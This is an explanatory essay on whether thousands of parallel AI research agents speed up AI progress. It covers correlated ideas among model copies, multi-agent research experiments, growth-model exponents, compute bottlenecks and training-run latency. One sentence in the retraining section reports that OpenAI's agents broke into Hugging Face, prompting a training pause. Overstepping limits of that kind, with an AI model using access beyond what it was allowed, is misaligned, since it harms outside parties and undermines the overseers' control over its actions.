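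The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The AI as Normal Technology team is also known for its skepticism about rapid self-improvement in AI, though it tried to offset this by recruiting collaborators with other views. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

These collaborators disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they committed to early conclusions and could not use feedback. If early commitment is the problem, running several agents separately may turn up a better direction, because each would commit to its own. If the model lacks the ideas, more copies of it won't supply them.

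## Do copies of one AI model have different ideas?

Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so if they also start with the same instructions, they tend to propose the same experiments first. Attempts are correlated if they tend to succeed or fail together or to choose the same idea, and a thousand correlated attempts can be only as useful as a dozen independent ones.

### Where the differences between copies come from

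A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same weights and prompt compute the same probabilities for the first token, so any difference between their plans begins with a different random draw. Copies diverge further once they read different results, but at the start of a project they have none.

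Much of this randomness changes the wording but not the idea. Suppose a model asked to speed up training proposes a smaller batch 90% of the time, a new learning rate schedule 9% of the time and something unusual 1% of the time. Of 1,000 copies, about 900 will propose the smaller batch and about ten something unusual.

Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 2, the sampling software takes the square root of each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a single token decided the idea, the split of 90, 9 and 1 would become about 70, 22 and 7. But temperature affects every other token too. An error with a one in 10,000 chance at each token would have a chance of about one in 100, so a 2,000-token program would contain about 20 errors on average instead of 0.2. A lab can use a high temperature for brainstorming and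 a low one for coding, but even then it gets few ideas to which the model assigns a very low probability.

The training that turns a language model into an assistant can narrow the range further. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that training models on human preferences substantially reduced the variety of their answers.

### What correlation does to best-of-k

The earlier figures for best-of-k assumed independent attempts. Suppose instead that every pair of attempts has correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Each score can then be written as

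score = μ + σ(√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × e)

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, Z is a random number that all the attempts share and e is one that each attempt draws for itself. Picking the best attempt selects for a high e, but it can't select for a high Z because every attempt has the same one. Z averages zero, so the expected gain from best-of-k is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent attempts.

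| Correlation ρ | Factor √(1 − ρ) | Gain from best of 1,000 (standard deviations) | Independent attempts with the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.24 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 2.81 | about 240 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.29 | about 56 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.62 | about 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.03 | about 4 |

In the earlier example of training recipes, a correlation of 0.75 would reduce the saving from the best of 1,000 recipes from about 18% to about 11.5%. At that correlation, even a million copies would do only about as well as 80 independent attempts.

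The formula assumes that every attempt's score is drawn from the same bell curve, that every pair of attempts is equally correlated, and that the lab can tell which attempt is best. If the agents occasionally have a brilliant idea, the scores have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, and extra copies help more than the table shows.

There is no good measurement of ρ for AI research, but OpenAI's MLE-bench results allow a rough estimate. If an attempt wins a medal whenever its score clears a fixed bar, a correlation of about 0.84 between attempts would explain why making eight attempts instead of one raised the share of competitions with a medal from 16.9% to only 34.1%. Part of that correlation arises because some competitions are harder than others, which would affect different models too, so replacing the copies with more varied agents would remove only some of it.

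### Six agents that could not see one another's work

Gao and colleagues, who built AutoScientists, also measured duplication directly. In one test, six agents running on the same model worked on Karpathy's autoresearch task without seeing one another's results. Five of them found the same first improvement, halving the batch size, within their first two experiments. Roughly a third of the 50 experiments the six agents ran in total were duplicates.

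The agents that got further then went in different directions, but their improvements ended up in incompatible programs, so nobody could combine them. The best of the six reached a score of 0.9833 (lower is better). A single agent that ran 50 experiments in sequence reached 0.9790, and the full AutoScientists team reached 0.9777. Identical runs typically differ by about 0.0007, so noise in the scores alone is unlikely to explain these gaps, though each result comes from one search. Duplication may have contributed to the gaps, but so may the small number of experiments. Each isolated agent could run only about eight, which left little room to build on its own results.

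Isolation hurt scores more on some tasks than on others. On a drug safety task, isolated agents scored 0.853 and the full team 0.867, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On a task about how cells communicate, isolated agents scored 0.435 and the full team 0.924.

Whole teams of agents can also repeat one another. Gao's group ran AutoScientists three times on the same protein prediction problem, starting from the same existing method. All three runs arrived at the same two main changes, which were to give the model more kinds of evidence and to rescale its targets nonlinearly. Three runs of a single agent found the first change but never the second.

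### How alike are the ideas of different models?

If copies of one model are too similar, a lab could use several models. But models from different companies also resemble one another, perhaps because they learn from much of the same text.

In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues compared different models' answers to open-ended questions from real users, and called the similarity they found an "Artificial Hivemind". When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Across a larger set of questions, the average similarity between answers from different models was 71–82%, by a measure that compares meaning as well as wording. Answers from a single model were often even more alike.

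Different models also often make the same mistakes. In a 2025 study of more than 350 models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered wrongly on one set of questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more strongly correlated, even when different companies had made them.

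In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked experts to judge research ideas about language models without knowing who had written them. The experts rated a model's ideas as more novel on average than those of human researchers. But when Si's team had the model generate 4,000 ideas on one topic, only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. A lab may therefore do better using the model to find one good idea, but it won't get a thousand different ones that way.

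Better prompts can recover some of the variety. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch asked GPT-4 for new products for college students. With simple prompts, its ideas were more alike than those of groups of students. When the prompt told the model to list short ideas first and then make them bolder and more different from one another, the average similarity fell to 0.255, close to the students' 0.243. However, inventing a cheap product for students is much easier than inventing an optimizer.

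### A society of 936 agents

These studies mostly looked at single answers. In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published a preprint on what agents do over several months. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. Humans chose the topics and set up hardware and budgets. The agents wrote 936 studies, posted them on a shared server, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages.

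The agents' research was more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer new concepts, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026). Two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 similar human preprints on a ten-point scale, without seeing the authors' names. The agents' work scored about two points higher for rigor and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The novelty gap was much larger in continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones.

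| Continual learning papers | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

The second comparison favors the humans, because their papers had all been accepted at major conferences and the agents' studies had not gone through any such selection. The first comparison is also doubtful, because the Gemini judges read only the text, and every text-only judge the project hosted itself failed a simple test with scrambled words.

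Low novelty also doesn't show that the agents had the same ideas, since 936 agents could each have a different unoriginal one. Two other findings are more direct evidence of correlation. Maier reports that agents running on the same model families shared blind spots when they judged research. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Even with a shared server, citation chains between the agents' studies were no deeper than expected by chance, so there is little sign that the agents built long sequences of work on one another's results.

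Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, an evaluation that involved working scientists.

### Shared records and assigned directions

The simplest way to reduce duplication is to share a record of what has been tried. In another AutoScientists test, the agents shared their best program, a log of results and lists of dead ends, but could not comment on one another's proposals. They reached 0.9814, somewhat better than the isolated agents' 0.9833. But they needed about 1.85 times as many experiments as a team that could also discuss its plans, because different groups tested the same ranges of settings.

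A log of results can't prevent two agents from starting the same experiment at the same time. This matters little when a run takes five minutes, but if a run takes three months, hundreds of copies could start the same experiment before the first result arrives. To avoid this, they would have to announce their plans as well as their results. AutoScientists does part of this by giving each team a queue, from which an agent claims an experiment before running it.

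A list of dead ends can steer every agent away from an idea that failed only because of noise, or because it needs another change that nobody has made yet. AutoScientists lets an agent retry a rejected range if it explains what is different this time. A list of failures also doesn't supply new ideas. The single agent that received one in the earlier comparison found no improvements in 100 experiments.

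A lab can also give copies different starting points, for example by telling one group to work on the optimizer and another on the architecture. Gao's group tried this with teams fixed in advance. The agents shared all their results and could discuss them, but they reached only 0.9833, the same as isolated agents. When the group copied the exact teams and hypotheses from a successful run and kept them fixed, the score improved to 0.9794, still worse than the 0.9777 that agents reached when they could regroup. Good starting points helped, but they became less useful as the easy gains in each area ran out.

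AutoScientists also has rules that force variety. Each analyst proposes two experiments at a time. They must pursue different directions, and at least one must test a bold change, such as changing the model's size by 10% or more. The researchers did not test these rules separately.

### Mixing models

Suppose all models are equally good, and attempts have a correlation of 0.75 when they come from copies of one model and 0.5 when they come from different models. A thousand copies of one model are then equivalent to about 12 independent attempts, and 200 copies of each of five models to about 27. Even 1,000 different models would be equivalent to only about 56. In this example, using five models instead of one more than doubles the number of equivalent independent attempts, but most of the loss from correlation remains. Mixing models would help less if the others were weaker than the best one.

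The most promising results with mixed models come from Station, a simulated research community. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave Station's agents the research questions of three recent machine learning papers, without the papers' results or web access, and counted how many of the original findings they rediscovered. Station starts with three agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5, each with a different research style. Every agent works alone for its first 20 turns before it gets access to the others' papers and messages. Agents leave after at most 150 turns, and their replacements also start alone.

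Station rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average. With the same experiment time, OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a lead agent delegates work to others, rediscovered 15.4%. The AI Scientist-v2, which Du and Chung ran separately with each of the three models, rediscovered between 14.4% and 20.6%.

This fits the idea that variety helps, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Du and Chung removed two other features, a supervisor that keeps agents from abandoning their projects and regular prompts to reflect on their direction. Station's score on one of the three tasks fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still about three times the best rival's. Something else in Station must explain the rest of the lead, possibly the mixture of models, the time agents spend alone, the shared library or the lack of a central planner. Du and Chung did not test these one at a time.

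Station's agents also had many poor ideas. Du and Chung asked an author of one of the original papers to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave three-quarters of the proposals a 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details.

### When to share results

Sharing results early saves agents from repeating one another's work and lets them combine improvements. In Meta's tests on machine learning competitions, workers that shared solutions did much better than workers that made separate attempts. But agents that share results also see which approach is ahead. If most of them then work on that approach, few are left to develop one that starts badly but would have won after ten more experiments.

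Experiments with people have measured how seeing others' solutions affects problem solving. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran a programming contest on a biology problem in which some contestants could see others' solutions during the contest. These contestants improved existing approaches efficiently but tried a narrower range of approaches. In 2018, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer had groups of three solve route-planning puzzles. People who always saw their partners' answers did better on average than people who worked alone, but found the best solution less often. Groups that saw one another's answers only some of the time did well on both measures.

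Station has its agents work alone for 20 turns for the same reason. But people working alone bring different ideas to a problem, and copies of one model may not. In Gao's test, the main effect of isolation was that the agents made the same first discovery five times. Working alone first should therefore help more when the agents run on different models or start from different evidence. For identical copies, it may be better to share plans and failures immediately and withhold only the scores, because scores draw agents toward the leader. None of these studies tested that combination.

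### Human researchers repeat one another too

Human scientists often duplicate each other's work, as the lists of simultaneous discoveries show. In a survey that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, more than 60% of scientists said someone else had published their result first at least once in their careers. Some repetition is useful as a check. For example, AutoScientists reruns any improvement small enough to be noise.

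Copies of one model are more likely than human researchers to start with the same idea, because humans differ in training, taste and stubbornness. But copies can tell one another what they are working on within seconds. Human researchers often keep their work secret until publication, so two groups can spend a year on the same project without knowing it.

Trammell calls the sameness of today's models a severe limitation. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, he writes, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He also thinks the limitation could be temporary, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains, so labs could eventually train a team of AI researchers to be more varied than a human team of the same size. This is a conjecture, and the most accurate models make correlated errors,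 which suggests that such variety won't arise by default. A lab would also have to make its AI researchers different without making many of them worse.

Trammell proposes measuring the problem by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same task, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and seeing when extra agents mostly repeat work. Gao's group did a small version with the autoresearch task, where lower scores are better. Teams of two, four and nine agents all reached about 0.9777, while a team of 14 did worse, at 0.9821. The group ran each team size only once, and all the agents used the same model, so the test doesn't show whether a more varied team of 14 would have done better.

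## How do growth models count researchers who work at the same time?

Forecasters have millions of AI researchers in mind, far more than a team of 14 agents, and nobody can yet run a test on that scale. They rely instead on an equation that economists developed to explain growth in whole economies. The equation combines the effects of duplicated work, poor coordination and waiting for results in a single exponent, the parallelization penalty λ.

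### The standard equation

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. In its usual form,

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and R is the research effort, such as the number of researchers. For AI software, A might double each time the computation needed for the same performance halves.

The exponent λ describes how much faster technology improves when more people work on it at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, some researchers duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls this "stepping-on-toes". The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the level of technology, A, rises. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 29% unless research effort rises.

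Suppose a lab suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers. If λ is 0.5, progress speeds up by 1,000^0.5, or about 32 times. If λ is 0.75, it speeds up about 178 times.

The equation puts no upper limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With λ at 0.5, a quadrillion times as many researchers would make about a year's progress every second, though almost any training run takes longer than a second.

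When some experiments depend on the results of others, λ falls as the number of parallel slots grows. In the earlier project of 2,000 one-day experiments with a longest chain of 40, going from one slot to ten makes the work at least 8.3 times as fast, equivalent to a λ of 0.92 or more. Going from 100 slots to 1,000 makes it at most 1.5 times as fast, equivalent to a λ of 0.18 or less. Someone who measured λ with a small workforce and assumed it was constant would greatly overestimate how fast a large one could work.

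### When AI supplies the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and A measures how efficiently they run. Doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ − β).

With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.68. Ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.71. Together these effects multiply the growth rate by 1.19, so each doubling of A takes less time than the last. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.75, the combined factor is 0.84 and progress slows. Progress accelerates when λ/β is above 1. Economists call this ratio r, the returns to research effort.

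This way of counting assumes that quantity can substitute for quality. Tadepalli points out that under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He considers that implausible, so his own model divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do. The tasks left to people then limit total research capacity. With his preferred value for how easily one task can substitute for another, AI that did 90% of tasks could multiply research capacity by at most about 366, however many copies ran.

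That limit rises as AI learns to do more tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

### Estimating λ

Researchers usually estimate the exponents λ and β from the history of a field, but if growth was steady, they can recover only the ratio λ/β. If technology doubled 1.5 times for every doubling of research effort, the ratio is 1.5. Many pairs of values give that ratio, and they have very different implications.

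| λ | β | Immediate speedup from 1,000 times as many researchers | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A, if AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | about 31,600 times | 1.41 times |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 178 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 8 times | 1.07 times |

Progress accelerates in all three rows, but far more gradually in the last. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates in the long run, and λ determines how much a sudden increase in researchers helps.

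The most widely used estimates for AI come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, by Epoch AI's Ho and Whitfill (2025). They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with estimates of how fast software improved. The table shows their results for two fields next to others that Tadepalli collected, including one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

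| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so the data fit both acceleration and slowdown. Ho and Whitfill also describe serious problems with their data. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition. They had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant. That makes it especially hard to separate λ from β, and the separate estimates probably depend heavily on the starting assumptions of their statistical method.

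Chan and colleagues add that compute also grew rapidly during the years these estimates cover. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, in which case r would be lower if a lab's compute stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, so the true value could be higher.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell objects to the form R^λ because it rises without limit as researchers are added. If no number of engineers could double the productivity of his imagined robot factory in ten minutes, then effective research effort must have a limit. He argues that this effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide up work and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example of this technology.

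Better tools raise the ceiling, but at any given moment the tools that exist can make use of only so many researchers.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical estimates of λ come from periods when research was below the ceiling and provide little evidence of where the ceiling is.

He distinguishes three cases by how fast the ceiling rises after automation. The table illustrates them with a simplified version of his model, again with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, in which there are already enough AI researchers for the ceiling to matter.

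| Growth in usable researchers with each doubling of A | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 1.19 times | The ceiling rises as fast as the workforce, and progress accelerates as in the standard equation |
| 1.74 times | 1.07 times | Progress accelerates, but more slowly |
| 1.59 times | No change | Growth is faster than before automation but stays steady |

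If the ceiling rose even more slowly, by 1.41 times with each doubling of A, the growth rate would fall by about 8% per doubling. Acceleration in this model therefore still requires r above 1, but that is no longer enough. Whether growth accelerates also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, which hardly anyone has studied.

Trammell argues that running every possible experiment at once is not a feasible way to avoid the ceiling. A model with 10 trillion one-bit weights has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. With current technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

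He accepts that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and logs. He expects this to raise the ceiling in one large jump, possibly followed by slower gains. Agents that exchanged their internal states directly might coordinate even better, but they would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

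Ho and Whitfill had already made a similar point, writing that infinitely many Alec Radfords could not make infinite software progress in five minutes. They said an earlier version of Trammell's model fixes the problem but makes the returns to research harder to estimate. Chan and colleagues use the standard equation in their own calculation, but they cite Trammell's paper as a reason to doubt that the equation holds for extremely large workforces. Economists have mostly checked the equation against growth of a few percent a year.

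Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes a ceiling on how capable AI can become from a limit on how quickly it can improve. Trammell's constraint limits the speed of improvement, so it could delay a given level of capability for a long time without making it unreachable.

Trammell agrees that AI researchers could also work on parallelization technology, but notes that this is itself research, so the same constraints apply. For instance, a lab that built a training simulator would have to check it against real runs before using it.

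He proposes a test in which increasingly large groups of agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time. The time is fixed because a longer test would mix the effect of agents duplicating work with the effect of remaining improvements getting harder to find. He would also vary how much the lab invests in coordination tools, to see whether that changes the point at which extra agents stop helping.

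In the paper behind his article, Trammell suggests studying the speedrun's past improvements as well, to see how many work independently and how many help only when another is already in place.

### Do returns to more agents shrink even faster?

In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that a power law with exponent λ is the wrong formula for agents, because even a small exponent overstates the gain from adding more of them. With λ at 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many researchers. At 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the clearest experiments with larger teams of agents fit a logarithmic curve or something weaker.

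If each tenfold increase in agents adds as much speed as the original team had, a thousand times as many agents would be four times as fast, and a million times as many would be seven times as fast. With λ at 0.5, they would be 32 and 1,000 times as fast. Logarithmic returns would also end the feedback loop. If research gets harder by a fixed percentage with each doubling of A, that difficulty eventually outgrows any logarithm, so progress slows even if AI does all the work.

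Naam contrasts this with Chan and colleagues, who he says assume that doubling research labor speeds up software progress about 2.6 times. That number does not appear in their paper, but it is correct because their supplementary calculation uses a λ of 1.40, and 2^1.40 is about 2.6. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields to get that λ, and did the same to get a β of 1.01.

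The paper offers no separate reason to expect returns this large. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that a thousand times as many researchers would together work about 15,800 times as fast, with no loss from duplication. Yet it also lists duplicated effort and the difficulty of dividing up research as obstacles to rapid progress. Other versions of the model, including Tadepalli's, rule out any λ above 1.

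But replacing 1.40 with a lower number would not by itself overturn the paper's conclusion. The historical data mostly determine r, so if λ was lower in the past, β was lower too. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed at about 1.39, progress would still accelerate, but a tenfold increase in the growth rate would take about 24 doublings of A instead of 8.5, and the initial jump from adding researchers would be far smaller.

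Naam's argument is stronger if AI agents are harder to use in parallel than the human researchers behind the historical data. Suppose λ was 1 for people and β was 0.7, so r was about 1.4. If λ is 0.5 for copies of one AI model and ideas get harder to find at the same rate, r drops to about 0.7 and the loop fades out. Evidence that copies of one model tend to have the same ideas makes this plausible. But copies could also work in parallel better than people if they shared results instantly, and no study has compared the two at a large enough scale to tell.

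The experiments Naam relies on also measure something different from λ. He mainly asks whether more agents can solve harder problems, and he agrees that they can solve many problems faster. Research progress needs both. A team's score on a fixed set of problems has to flatten as it approaches the maximum, but a team that has leveled off on one problem can move to the next.

OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't answer the question either because, as Naam points out, the number of agents doesn't show what the additional ones contributed.

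Naam also cites usage data from OpenAI, whose researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens counted as researchers and experiments as progress, λ would be about 0.1. But more tokens don't create more chips, so a shortage of compute could explain the same numbers.

He tentatively estimates that today's feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is closer to sustaining itself. They calculate that, for the loop to sustain itself, a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that a one-point gain has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived. They call the calculation tentative and say the effect has recently been growing.

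### Too few chips or too many steps?

Economists use another number, the elasticity of substitution σ, to measure how well labor can replace compute. If σ is above 1, a lab with fixed compute can keep speeding up by adding researchers, who might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, so extra researchers eventually add almost nothing without more chips.

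Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, based on how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. A σ of 2.58 means that labor substitutes easily for compute.

They then changed how they counted compute. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, the relevant measure is how many experiments of that size a lab can run, and this number doesn't rise when the lab's largest model grows as fast as its compute. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

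The data aren't enough to tell which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, extra researchers always help but count for less. Ho and Whitfill estimate that assuming a σ of 1 would cut their values of r by about two-thirds, putting them all below 1.

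Even with σ below 1, progress could speed up a lot before reaching the limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calculates that when labor and compute start out equally important, unlimited AI labor could speed up progress by at most about 32 times if σ is 0.83 and about 6 times if σ is 0.71, a typical figure for manufacturing. He thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible for AI research, because abundant researchers could shrink experiments and stop bad ones early. He also notes that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, but software progress hasn't slowed.

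A commenter on Davidson's post raised a deeper problem by applying the same formula to an imaginary AI company with all its present chips but only one slow employee. The formula implies that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed up the company's work only about fourfold, but real companies already work far more than four times as fast as that employee would. The ceiling assumes that labor and compute are in balance today, and nobody has shown that they are.

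A shortage of compute and a long chain of experiments can limit research speed by the same amount. Suppose two labs each get a million times as many AI researchers, with no duplicated work. The first lab is short of chips and has a σ of 0.83, so its research becomes about 24 times as fast. The second has plenty of chips but must run its experiments in sequence, and it can complete that sequence at most 24 times as fast as today. The table shows how fast each lab's research would be, relative to today, after one further change.

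| Further change | Lab short of chips | Lab with a long chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 |
| Ten times as many chips for experiments | about 200 | 24 |
| The same number of chips, each twice as fast | 45 | 48 |
| Half as many sequential steps, with the same total computation | 24 | 48 |

Faster chips would help the second lab this much only if training runs take up nearly all the time in its chain. More efficient training could also help both labs, since each experiment would use less computation and finish sooner. The gain would disappear if a lab used the savings to train larger models, as AI companies have mostly done with their extra hardware.

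## How much calendar time would training latency cost automated AI research?

In the standard growth equation, every improvement in AI software immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. But many improvements change how a model learns, and these help the AI researchers only after the lab has trained a new model.

Suppose a lab's software doubles in efficiency every month, and the lab starts a new 100-day training run as soon as the last one ends. A new idea then waits 50 days on average for the next run to start and another 100 for that run to finish. In those 150 days, the lab's best methods double in efficiency five times, so its AI researchers typically run on software about 32 times less efficient than the lab's best. With 30-day runs, the average wait is 45 days and the gap is about threefold.

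### Retraining each generation

Tom Davidson estimated how much calendar time this delay would add in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note for the research organization Forethought. A software intelligence explosion is a period of fast, accelerating software progress that might begin once AI systems do all AI research.

Davidson earlier estimated that, ignoring retraining, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The number could be as low as two or higher than ten. To account for retraining, he splits progress into two steps, improving the software and training a new model with it. To double the overall pace, a lab has to halve the time for each step. Five doublings of efficiency halve the time for the first step. A sixth halves the training time by letting the lab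 train an equally capable model with half the computation. Each doubling of the pace therefore takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

The extra doubling matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the number needed to two.

By this argument, retraining slows acceleration but never stops it, because training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. The table shows how short they would have to become if they initially take 90 days.

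| Pace of progress, relative to the start | Software doublings so far | Length of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 days |
| 2 | 6 | 45 days |
| 4 | 12 | 22 days |
| 8 | 18 | 11 days |
| 16 | 24 | 6 days |

Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models of the explosion. They begin when AI takes over all AI research and software progress is already about ten times as fast as today. Without retraining, the lab uses all its compute to find better algorithms, which take effect immediately. With retraining, it uses half its compute to find algorithms and half for training. The table shows how many months pass before AI capabilities become infinite in the model. Infinity stands in for whatever limit they would reach in reality.

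| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

A first training run of 100 days makes the explosion take about three times as long, and a 30-day run makes it take about twice as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months if training runs still take three months when it begins, unless the lab can make large gains without retraining.

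These delays are much larger than 20% because the spreadsheet combines very fast progress with runs as long as today's. The theoretical argument assumes that labs shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. So the delay from retraining depends a lot on whether full automation arrives suddenly or gradually.

Some of the delay in the spreadsheet comes from the lab having only half as much compute for research, not from waiting for training. The lab in this model also never retrains from scratch, despite the note's title. New training adds to the training already done, so the AI researchers get a little better every day. Their effective training compute is 2.5 times the original after 100 days and 13 times after 200 (the note's text gives 100 times, which does not match its table). If the lab had to retrain from scratch, the AI researchers would not improve until a run had finished.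 Davidson links to a version by Ege Erdil that requires retraining from scratch, but does not report its results.

### Can runs keep getting shorter?

The theoretical argument assumes that a lab can halve the length of a training run each time training efficiency doubles. Davidson warns that retraining could delay the explosion much more if labs can't run enough of the training in parallel.

Whether they can depends on the kind of improvement. If a new method needs half as many updates, the run takes half as long. If it halves the computation per update instead, the run shortens by less, because communication between the chips takes as long as before. In the earlier example, where each update takes four seconds of computation and one of communication, halving the computation six times would cut the update from five seconds to about 1.06. The run would use 1/64 of the computation but be only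 4.7 times as fast, and any large further speedup would have to come from a faster network or fewer updates.

Labs would also have to choose shorter runs, which they have not done so far. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, Davidson's argument would require runs of about nine days. That is within Epoch AI's upper bound of about a month at that pace, but the bound is not a reason for labs to make runs that short.

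Steps other than training also add time between an idea and a better AI researcher. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. The pause was longer than an entire run in the last two rows of the first table, and more efficient training would not have shortened it.

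### Companies with a week, a year or fifty years

A 2025 thought experiment compares three imaginary companies to address the related question of how much progress depends on researchers' time and talent when total computation stays the same.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
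| Their quality | Median at a frontier lab today | Typical of a lab that hired quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI copies of top researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. One calendar year feels like 50 years to them, so 10 million chips seem to do the work of only 200,000.

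The author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar but includes a larger increase in headcount, so it should speed up research at least tenfold, and the author's best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster has to explain why today's speed of thought is special.

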